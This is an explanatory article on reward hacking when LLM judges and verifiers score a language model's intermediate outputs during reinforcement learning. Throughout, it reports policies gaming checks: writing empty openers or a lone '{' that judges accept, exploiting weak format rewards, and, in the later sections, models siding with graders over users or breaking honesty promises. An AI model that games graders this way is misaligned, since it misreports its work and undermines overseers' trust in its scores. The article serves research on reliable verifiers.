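# Reward hacking when LLM judges and verifiers score a model's intermediate outputs

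## How checks on intermediate work become rewards

Reinforcement learning scores a language model's attempts at a task and updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, earns zero for every intermediate token, and receives a single reward at the end. Many developers now add smaller rewards for parts of the work, such as a valid citation or a sound reasoning step. Each of these rewards needs an automatic check, and a model can learn to pass it without doing the work the check is meant to verify, which researchers call reward hacking.

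In this field, the policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including reasoning, tool calls and answer. A verifier is anything that decides whether an output passes a check. It can be a rule in code, a trained scorer, or a second language model instructed to grade (an LLM judge).

### One question, several places to score

*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes search agents in which the policy reasons, writes a query between search tags and receives a document, repeating these steps until it writes an answer between answer tags. A policy asked "In which city was the director of the 1927 film *Metropolis* born?" should find Fritz Lang with one search and Vienna with another. If the policy must also cite a page for each claim, a designer could attach a score in at least five places.

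| Part of the rollout | What a check could test | Typical verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | The tags are present and in order | Rule |
| "First I need the director's name" | The step is sound | Process reward model |
| The query and the document it returns | The document is one that holds the needed fact | Rule, using documents that annotators marked |
| "Lang was born in Vienna", with a citation | The cited page supports the sentence | LLM judge |
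| "Vienna" | The answer matches the key | Rule |

Only the last row is an outcome reward, meaning it depends solely on the final answer. The search step, the reasoning step and the cited sentence are intermediate outputs. A sub-reward is a reward for any one checkable property, including format.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score steps one at a time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the score for step $i$ as $r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$, where $p$ is the problem, $\tau_{1:i-1}$ is the steps so far and $\tau_i$ is the new step. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution with one number.

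Working systems combine these checks. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to test claims against retrieved evidence. It uses a format rule, a label reward and an evidence reward that is highest when the model retrieves all the true evidence and nothing irrelevant. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) scores the evidence cited in a search agent's rollout against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the specific question the agent is answering.

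### Why designers want more than the final answer

An outcome reward is easy to compute when an answer key exists, but it is sparse. A rollout may contain a dozen decisions, and the only feedback on them is one number at the end.

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on 9,000 questions using a popular 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They then discovered that the copy lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of the questions, so no search could have found the full evidence. The agent rewarded only for exact answer matches still got 1,697 of these questions right at least once, presumably from memory. On 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever searches preceded a correct guess. In a separate test on questions with annotated documents, this agent's recall of the supporting documents was 37.2%,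 compared with 41.7% for the same model without the training.

Sub-rewards for intermediate work seem like an obvious way to fix the problems with rewarding only the final answer. *Veri-R1* justifies its evidence reward as a guard against lucky guesses. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) rewarded the retrieval of relevant documents so that the policy could still learn from rollouts with wrong final answers.

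Rewarding intermediate steps helps less than the diagnosis suggests. That retrieval reward brought little benefit, perhaps because good searches already lead to right answers, which earn the outcome reward. When Zhao and colleagues compared one outcome-only method with three that assign credit to single steps, the outcome-only method had the best average accuracy in three of five settings. One of the step-level methods raised recall from 40.0% to 49.6%, but it also raised the overlap rate, where lower is better, from 7.6% to 10.5%. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues finds that the advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning than in picking the best of several finished solutions. Yang and colleagues also point out that every added reward term gives the policy something else to exploit.

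### Adding the scores up

The commonest way to combine two scores is a weighted sum:

$$R = \lambda \, R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda)\, R_{\text{answer}}$$

Both scores are 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight on format. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the answer a weight of 0.9, so $\lambda = 0.1$ in this notation. A right answer in the right format earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and a wrong answer in a broken format earns 0.

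Rewards with more terms are common. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), on recognizing emotions from several kinds of input, sums six terms. Accuracy has a weight of 4, evidence and grounding 2 each, citation 1, and two protocol checks 0.5 each. In principle, a rollout with an accuracy score of zero could still get 6 of the 10 available points.

A format reward can steer training on hard problems even when it is much smaller than the reward for a right answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows that on such problems the policy almost never finds the right answer but can easily produce the right format, so it can raise its total reward mainly through the format score. Some designers multiply the two scores instead of adding them, so that a correct answer in the wrong format earns nothing.

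### From reward to update: GRPO

A reward affects a model only when a training method uses it to update the model. Most of the studies here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares rollouts of the same question with one another.

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The verifiers score them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
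3. Each reward becomes an advantage, the weight with which training makes that rollout more or less likely. With $\mu$ as the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of those rewards, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. The update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a KL penalty adds a cost for drifting away from the model's behaviour before training.

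Here is a group of four scored by the weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.1$. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation (dividing by $G-1$) is 0.469.

| Rollout | Format | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1.0 | +1.49 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0.1 | −0.43 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 0.1 | −0.43 |
| 4 | broken | wrong | 0.0 | −0.64 |

This is what a designer would want. Training strongly reinforces the correct rollout and penalises the tidy wrong answers slightly less than the untidy one.

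Now suppose the question is too hard and rollout 1 also fails. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with mean 0.075 and standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Training now reinforces three wrong answers because of their tags. Cutting $\lambda$ to 0.01 would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it matters only when the rewards are nearly equal. Without the format term, all four rewards and advantages would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A sub-reward is attractive because it provides a signal where the outcome reward has none, but this also means that on hard questions the policy has only the sub-reward to follow.

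GRPO can also use step scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version in which a PRM scores the end of every step and the method normalizes those scores across the whole group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end of the rollout. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better at mathematics than the outcome-only version.

The procedure uses a score the same way whether or not the output deserved it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs.

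### When the score and the work come apart

Training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap for a prompt $x$ and output $y$ as the true objective minus the proxy, $\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards outputs with a high $\tilde r$ and a worse $r^{*}$.

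Nobody can observe $r^{*}$ directly, so experimenters substitute a reference reward, a more trusted score of the same outputs that isn't used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with one LLM judge and evaluated them with a panel of three stronger ones. The training judge and the panel marked the same answers against the same criteria, and their marks were added up the same way, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges. The panel is also fallible, since its members scored about 80% against human graders on a standard accuracy measure (macro-F1), which is in the range of agreement between humans.

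The gap between the proxy and correctness can widen quickly. In one GRPO experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), each run sampled only 320 responses. The share of test responses that the verifier accepted (the proxy) rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Part of the gap existed before this stage of training, when more than half of the accepted responses were already wrong, but it widened in all five repetitions.

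For LLM judges, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the score into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

$B$ is the judge's bias, such as extra credit for length or self-praise, and $\epsilon$ is noise. They define hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Noise raises and lowers rollouts' scores at random and tends to cancel over many groups. Bias raises the score every time the policy repeats the feature that triggers it, so training can reinforce that feature. The definition is strict because it excludes runs in which true quality rises slowly while bias rises quickly, even though much of the reward gain in such runs would come from bias.

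The classic measurement of this divergence predates GRPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect scorer before true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labelers, and its "gold" scores counted as the truth. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict those comparisons, then optimized a policy against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

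Simple curves fitted the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, they were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means more room before the decline. Larger proxy models and more comparison data both gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It acted like stopping early, although the authors warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

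Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how far a policy can usefully be optimized with a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Past $K \approx \log M$, further optimization adds no gain and risks harm. Doubling the useful budget therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Both studies establish the rise and fall, but they scored complete answers with trained preference models, so their numbers do not carry over to a citation check or a step score.

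### Three faults behind the gap

A proxy can part from its target for three reasons, and each needs a different repair.

The verifier may misapply its own criterion. For example, a rubric may ask for a diagnosis and a reason, and the judge may mark the criterion as met when the answer gives only the diagnosis. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave this kind of undeserved credit in 19.8% of single-criterion judgments on science answers, measured against the panel's majority. The figure was 5.5% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, so a better judge helps with this kind of error.

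A stronger judge helps much less when the criterion leaves out something that matters. The same team compared a policy trained with the stronger judge against the model it started from. Judges given the rubric rated the trained policy higher, while judges that assessed overall quality without a rubric rated the original model higher. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content. Whether a failure comes from misapplying the criterion or from an omission in it depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi observe that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a verifier error if the reward was supposed to reflect valid reasoning, but not if only the answer mattered.

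Even perfect verifiers with complete criteria can train the wrong behavior if the method combines or assigns their scores badly. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one rollout fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the other passes both, the advantages are the same, so the second success adds nothing. Normalizing each check separately before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. They also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often optimizes the easy one regardless of the weights. Scores can also be assigned to the wrong parts of a rollout. Under a plain outcome reward, every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so when the answer is wrong, a well-chosen first search is penalized as much as the misreading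 that caused the error.

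## How training finds a verifier's weak points

A fault in a verifier affects training only if the policy sometimes produces an output that triggers it. GRPO updates the policy on its own rollouts, so if a judge accepts a lone "{" as the answer to every maths problem but no rollout ever ends in a lone "{", the policy is never rewarded for it. Predicting which faults a policy will exploit therefore requires measuring both the judge and the policy. Researchers have mostly done this on final answers, where an answer key shows which accepted outputs are wrong. The same argument applies to a judge that scores a citation or a reasoning step, but the numbers measured on final answers don't.

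### Empty answers that judges accept

After a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found that the policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens.

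The team then gave ten empty answers (openers in several languages, punctuation marks, a blank space) to a range of judges. These are the false-positive rates on one of their five benchmarks, a set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
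| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Using a larger judge did not solve the problem. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty answers more than five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help either. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt did help, perhaps because a judge given the question can solve it, match its own solution to the reference, and reply yes without checking the policy's answer.

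Retraining the judge removed most of this weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned on the mixture accepted almost none of the ten strings, even though none of them appeared in the added examples. It also still agreed closely with human graders.

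Developers put up with such judges because rule-based verifiers have the opposite weakness of rejecting right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that more than 99% of the maths answers these verifiers accepted were right. But the verifiers also rejected 14% of right answers because of how the policy wrote them, for instance "180 minutes" where the answer key had "3 hours", and they rejected more as policies became stronger. When a small language model rechecked the answers the rules rejected, the trained policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

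The team then fine-tuned that small model to make it a better verifier, which raised its precision on labelled examples from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it became a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, its scores rose sharply above those GPT-4o gave the same policy, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with a long run of gibberish. Ordinary test sets contain few answers like these, so a verifier's accuracy on those sets is a poor predictor of how reliable its rewards will be in training.

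Huang and colleagues next tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The small model accepted many of them even before fine-tuning, including 23.6% of the answers made only of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. The policy trained against the original model never exploited this flaw, and the researchers guessed that their policies were too weak to find it. The verifier xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of the fakes. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

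A judge's false-positive rate depends on its prompt. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols 0.4% of the time in tests by Huang and colleagues, but accepted single punctuation marks between a third and half of the time in tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' prompt for untuned judges omits the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense. This probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups also used different problems.

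### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a simple account of why the policy exploited one of those two small verifiers and not the other. If a training step has $N$ rollouts, the policy produces a pattern in a share $\hat p$ of them, and the judge accepts the pattern at the false-positive rate FPR, then the pattern earns on average

$$E = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

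rewards per step. They call this quantity the pattern's exposure, and they predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

One of their runs shows how training can favor the pattern with the lower false-positive rate when the starting policy produces it more often. The run used 256 rollouts per step. At the start, 2.13% of the policy's answers included a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the result, and 0.59% included a claim that the answer was provable from theorems, without applying them. The judge accepted the first claim on 61% of problems and the second on 90%.

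- Boast: $256 \times 0.0213 \approx 5.5$ occurrences per step, and $5.5 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3$ rewards.
- Empty proof: $256 \times 0.0059 \approx 1.5$ occurrences per step, and $1.5 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$ rewards.

An audit of the judge alone would have flagged the empty proof, but the policy never used it. The policy was exploiting the boast instead by step 60.

### Testing the prediction

To test whether exposure was a cause, Lyu and colleagues had to control how often the policy produced each pattern before reinforcement learning began. They used 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues plus the opener "Thought process:". They briefly fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team made three versions of this starting policy, with each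 pattern at a different rate in each version.

Before training, the team measured each judge's false-positive rate for every pattern on 471 problems. They also measured how often each starting policy produced each pattern, using 4,000 samples per set of problems. This sampling took about 5% as many rollouts as one training run. The team then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge's verdict on the final answer as the only reward. Every ten steps, a rule-based checker compared fresh answers with the answer key, without affecting the reward. The team counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that showed it and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

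The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four core judges accounted for 24 runs, since each was used with both hard and easy problems and all three starting policies. Three other judges, held out to test whether the findings transferred, were used in nine runs on hard problems. The last three runs had no planted patterns.

Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the most frequently produced in only 2. In 5 runs, it led on neither measure.

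False-positive rates are still useful for the coarser task of identifying which patterns are at risk at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.937 at separating exploited from unexploited patterns in the core runs, while exposure scored 0.974. The verifier's ordinary accuracy scored 0.379, worse than chance.

The same runs are relevant to the question Huang and colleagues left open. On hard problems, policies with the same starting point exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and its untuned parent in one. The two verifiers had similar average acceptance rates for empty-symbol answers, but the fine-tuned one accepted the string "{" on 63% of problems and its parent on 13%. The acceptance rate for a single string can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points, so an audit has to test the strings the policy actually writes.

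Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The number of steps before the first exploited pattern took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, as one would expect if a pattern takes over after a fairly fixed number of rewards. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

### Runs with predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. Four of these repeated earlier runs with one pattern blocked by rule, to simulate a patch. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while false-positive rates did not predict it in any. Blocking the pattern exploited in a main run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern. In the fourth run, the pattern predicted from exposure had a false-positive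 rate of 30%, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers, so using the pattern barely raised an answer's chance of being accepted.

Planted patterns filled about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is an obvious weakness. The other six runs used only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure would conflict with one of its two factors. The table gives the first of two runs for each pair.

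| Judge | Pattern | Policy's rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Empty proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

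The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs, within the predicted window of steps.

These predictions are good, but the situation was contrived because the patterns were planted. Without planting, only 19 of the base policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure below 0.03, and none of the three unplanted runs showed exploitation within 300 steps. Exploitation could still appear in longer training. If the fitted relation between exposure and timing held at an exposure of 0.03, takeover would come after roughly 10,000 steps, but that is far outside the data. The study also covers only one small policy and patterns that the researchers already knew about.

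In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' collapsed run, the policy found its exploit without anyone planting it. This may be because the strings it found, "Thought process:" and "Solution", are the first words of many ordinary answers, so a policy produces them just by stopping early. A policy is less likely to write a lone "{". The most likely exploits for other checks are probably also fragments or slight distortions of what the policy already does.

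### Other evidence that starting rates matter

Several studies from late 2026 reach similar conclusions, though they don't study exploits of judges in particular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives that a behaviour present in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts, with average advantage $\bar A$, gains weight in each batch in proportion to $\pi \bar A$. The report also applies this update rule to the reward itself. With the one free constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual reward gains over 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79.

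*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, in a toy policy trained with GRPO, a trait the reward ignores still spreads if it tends to accompany rewarded outputs. A trait that no output displays cannot spread. Training can also make rare behaviours rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on games in which a key usually works but a hammer is occasionally better. When the model seldom tried the hammer, training cut its already small probability of using it by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

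The same effect can protect a flawed judge, because a rare exploit may disappear before training reinforces it enough to make it common. Anything that raises the exploit's starting rate is therefore dangerous, including fine-tuning data that contains a few examples of it.

### Why hard prompts are riskier

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the base policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation appeared only in the run on hard problems.

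The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this. Take a group of 8 rollouts in which the judge accepts a share $q$, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is $q$. The squared deviations from it add up to $8q(1-q)$, so the standard deviation, dividing by $G-1 = 7$, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted rollout therefore has the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

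If the judge accepts one rollout in eight, $q = 1/8$ and $A = \sqrt{6.125} \approx 2.47$. If it accepts six in eight, $q = 3/4$ and $A = \sqrt{0.292} \approx 0.54$. An accepted "{" therefore pushes the policy more than four times as hard when the other seven rollouts fail as when five of them pass. In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones early in training, so $A$ for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard set.

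An exploit also costs the policy something whenever the judge rejects it. Averaging over both outcomes, the expected advantage of producing a pattern is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

so a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. The boast, with its false-positive rate of 61%, is far above average on hard problems. On easy ones it is no better than an honest attempt, and training has no reason to favour it. Weighting this expression by the policy's rate of producing the pattern gave a slightly better predictor than exposure, with a score of 0.993 against 0.974 in the core runs, mainly because it correctly gave low ranks to patterns on easy problems.

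The formula also accounts for what happens after the first exploit takes over. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, "{" took over first. As it filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, the rate for "{" itself. "Thought process:" was still above average at 86%, and it had replaced "{" by step 300. The empty proof could have displaced the boast in the same way, but the policy had stopped producing empty proofs by then. Exposure predicts which exploit takes over first, but a longer run favours whichever surviving pattern the judge accepts most often.

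The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty was not the only thing that varied. But the practical lesson agrees with the earlier format-reward example, where the tags determined the update only when every rollout had the wrong answer. A judge needs to be most reliable on prompts where honest success is rare, and those are often the prompts developers most want the policy to learn from.

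### When the wrong answers crowd out the right ones

An exploit can also compete directly with correct work, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out when it wins. Let $a$ be the share of outputs the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs is $C = a(1-h)$, and over time it changes at the rate

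$$\dot C = (1-h)\,\dot a - a\,\dot h$$

The first term is the policy's gain from having more outputs accepted, and the second is its loss from wrong outputs making up a larger share of those accepted. When the second term is larger, reward rises while correctness falls. For example, if acceptance rises from 70% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 50% to 60%, reward goes up but correctness falls from 35% to 32%.

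A further proposition states when $h$ grows. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more likely. Then $h$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with $h$, so the more the policy already exploits the verifier, the more strongly training favours further exploitation. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that move the policy from failure towards correct work also favour the exploit, and a sufficiently negative value can reverse the growth. In a small simulated problem, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

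In the previous section's language-model experiment, where correctness collapsed, the researchers deliberately made cheating easy. The policy had to convert six digits into twelve by a given rule, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After fine-tuning on a mixture of demonstrations, the starting policy gave wrong but accepted answers 39.1% of the time and correct ones 30.5% of the time. Both earned the same reward, but the exploit was more common at the start. Correctness also collapsed with a second starting mixture in which the exploit was more common. These results fit the argument from exposure, although the researchers caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting mixture.

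### What the training logs cannot show

The same work proves that the training record alone is not enough to detect the problem. The record contains the prompts, the outputs, the verifier's verdicts and everything computed from them, and it would be identical if every accepted output were correct. A monitor that sees only this record therefore cannot tell whether exploitation is happening, and it cannot be guaranteed to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. An automatic correction based only on the record also cannot be guaranteed to reduce wrong outputs without risking correct ones, because the record would be the same if the wrong outputs were the correct ones and vice versa.

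The proofs assume that the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. A person who reads the logs and sees a column of "{" also knows that "{" is not the answer to a maths problem. Such outside knowledge makes crude exploits easy to spot. Recognising a citation that looks right but supports nothing takes a lot of work, so the result applies more strongly to exploits of that kind.

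A modest amount of outside information reversed the outcome in the digit task. The researchers revealed the true labels of accepted outputs and added a correction that pushed the policy away from the wrong ones. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, about 72 labels per run. However, the labels were perfect, and there was only one exploit, which was easy to label. The theory also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and the rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested fall well short of that.

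### From one exploit to a habit of pleasing the grader

A policy that writes "{" because doing so has earned rewards does not need any concept of a judge. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. Either can occur without the other. A well-known game-playing system steered a boat in circles to collect points without any concept of reward, and a reward-seeking model might decline to cheat on a coding test only because it expects the grader to notice.

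Reward-seeking would be a more serious result of training on flawed checks, because it could carry over to checks the model has never encountered. Training might select for it because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, while an exploit such as "{" earns reward only under judges that accept it. *Physics of RL* studies this in a toy mathematical model and finds that a sufficient variety of training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring which parts of training make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines.

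Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave alike whenever users and grader want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the two copies then write code differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows. A simpler version, with documents about only one party, had failed because models inferred that other parties shared the same preference.

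The team applied the method to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while choices between other parties changed little. In a separate test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

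The most direct evidence on whether a narrow exploit spreads comes from Højmark and colleagues, who compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. They measured how far each model shifted towards the coding style a grader was said to prefer. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Training had not rewarded this behaviour, so it had changed something more general than a single trick. However, both behaviours involve coding, and deliberately training a model to cheat is a much stronger push than occasionally giving it an undeserved sub-reward.

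The rise during ordinary training may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. If the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right, the variety of training tasks could explain such a difference, but testing this would require runs that differ only in task variety.

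## Format and surface checks

A format check is a rule that tests an output's layout. *Audio-R1* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, uses a typical one. An output scores 1 if its reasoning is inside one pair of tags and its answer is inside another, and 0 otherwise.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, prints a stricter rule for maths answers, which the policy must write inside a `\boxed{}` command:

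1. Find every place where a box opens. If there isn't exactly one, return nothing.
2. Read on from there, adding one for each opening brace and subtracting one for each closing brace.
3. When the count reaches zero, return the contents of the box, or nothing if it is empty.
4. If the text ends first, return nothing.

A separate program then compares the contents with the answer key. Similarly, a check on a tool call parses the call and confirms that the tool exists and the required arguments are present.

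Format and surface checks take almost no compute and apply their criteria exactly, but those criteria cover very little of the content. For example, a search agent that needs the birthplace of the director of *Metropolis* could pass a syntax check with a well-formed query about the weather in Paris.

Designers often give a lot of reward for passing format checks, which are easy to satisfy. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, keep three fixed rewards in every run. Properly paired tags earn 3 points. Each of four tags earns another 0.5 if it appears exactly once and loses 1 if it doesn't. The answer itself scores between −2.5 and 3. A response with no tags therefore scores −6.5, a plainly wrong answer in perfect tags scores 3.5, and a right answer in perfect tags scores 8. Going from no tags to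 a wrong answer in perfect tags adds 10 points, more than twice the 4.5 added by then getting the answer right.

Some systems do not need a format reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) has none because its software must parse each round of output to build the next prompt, so a malformed round ends the attempt anyway.

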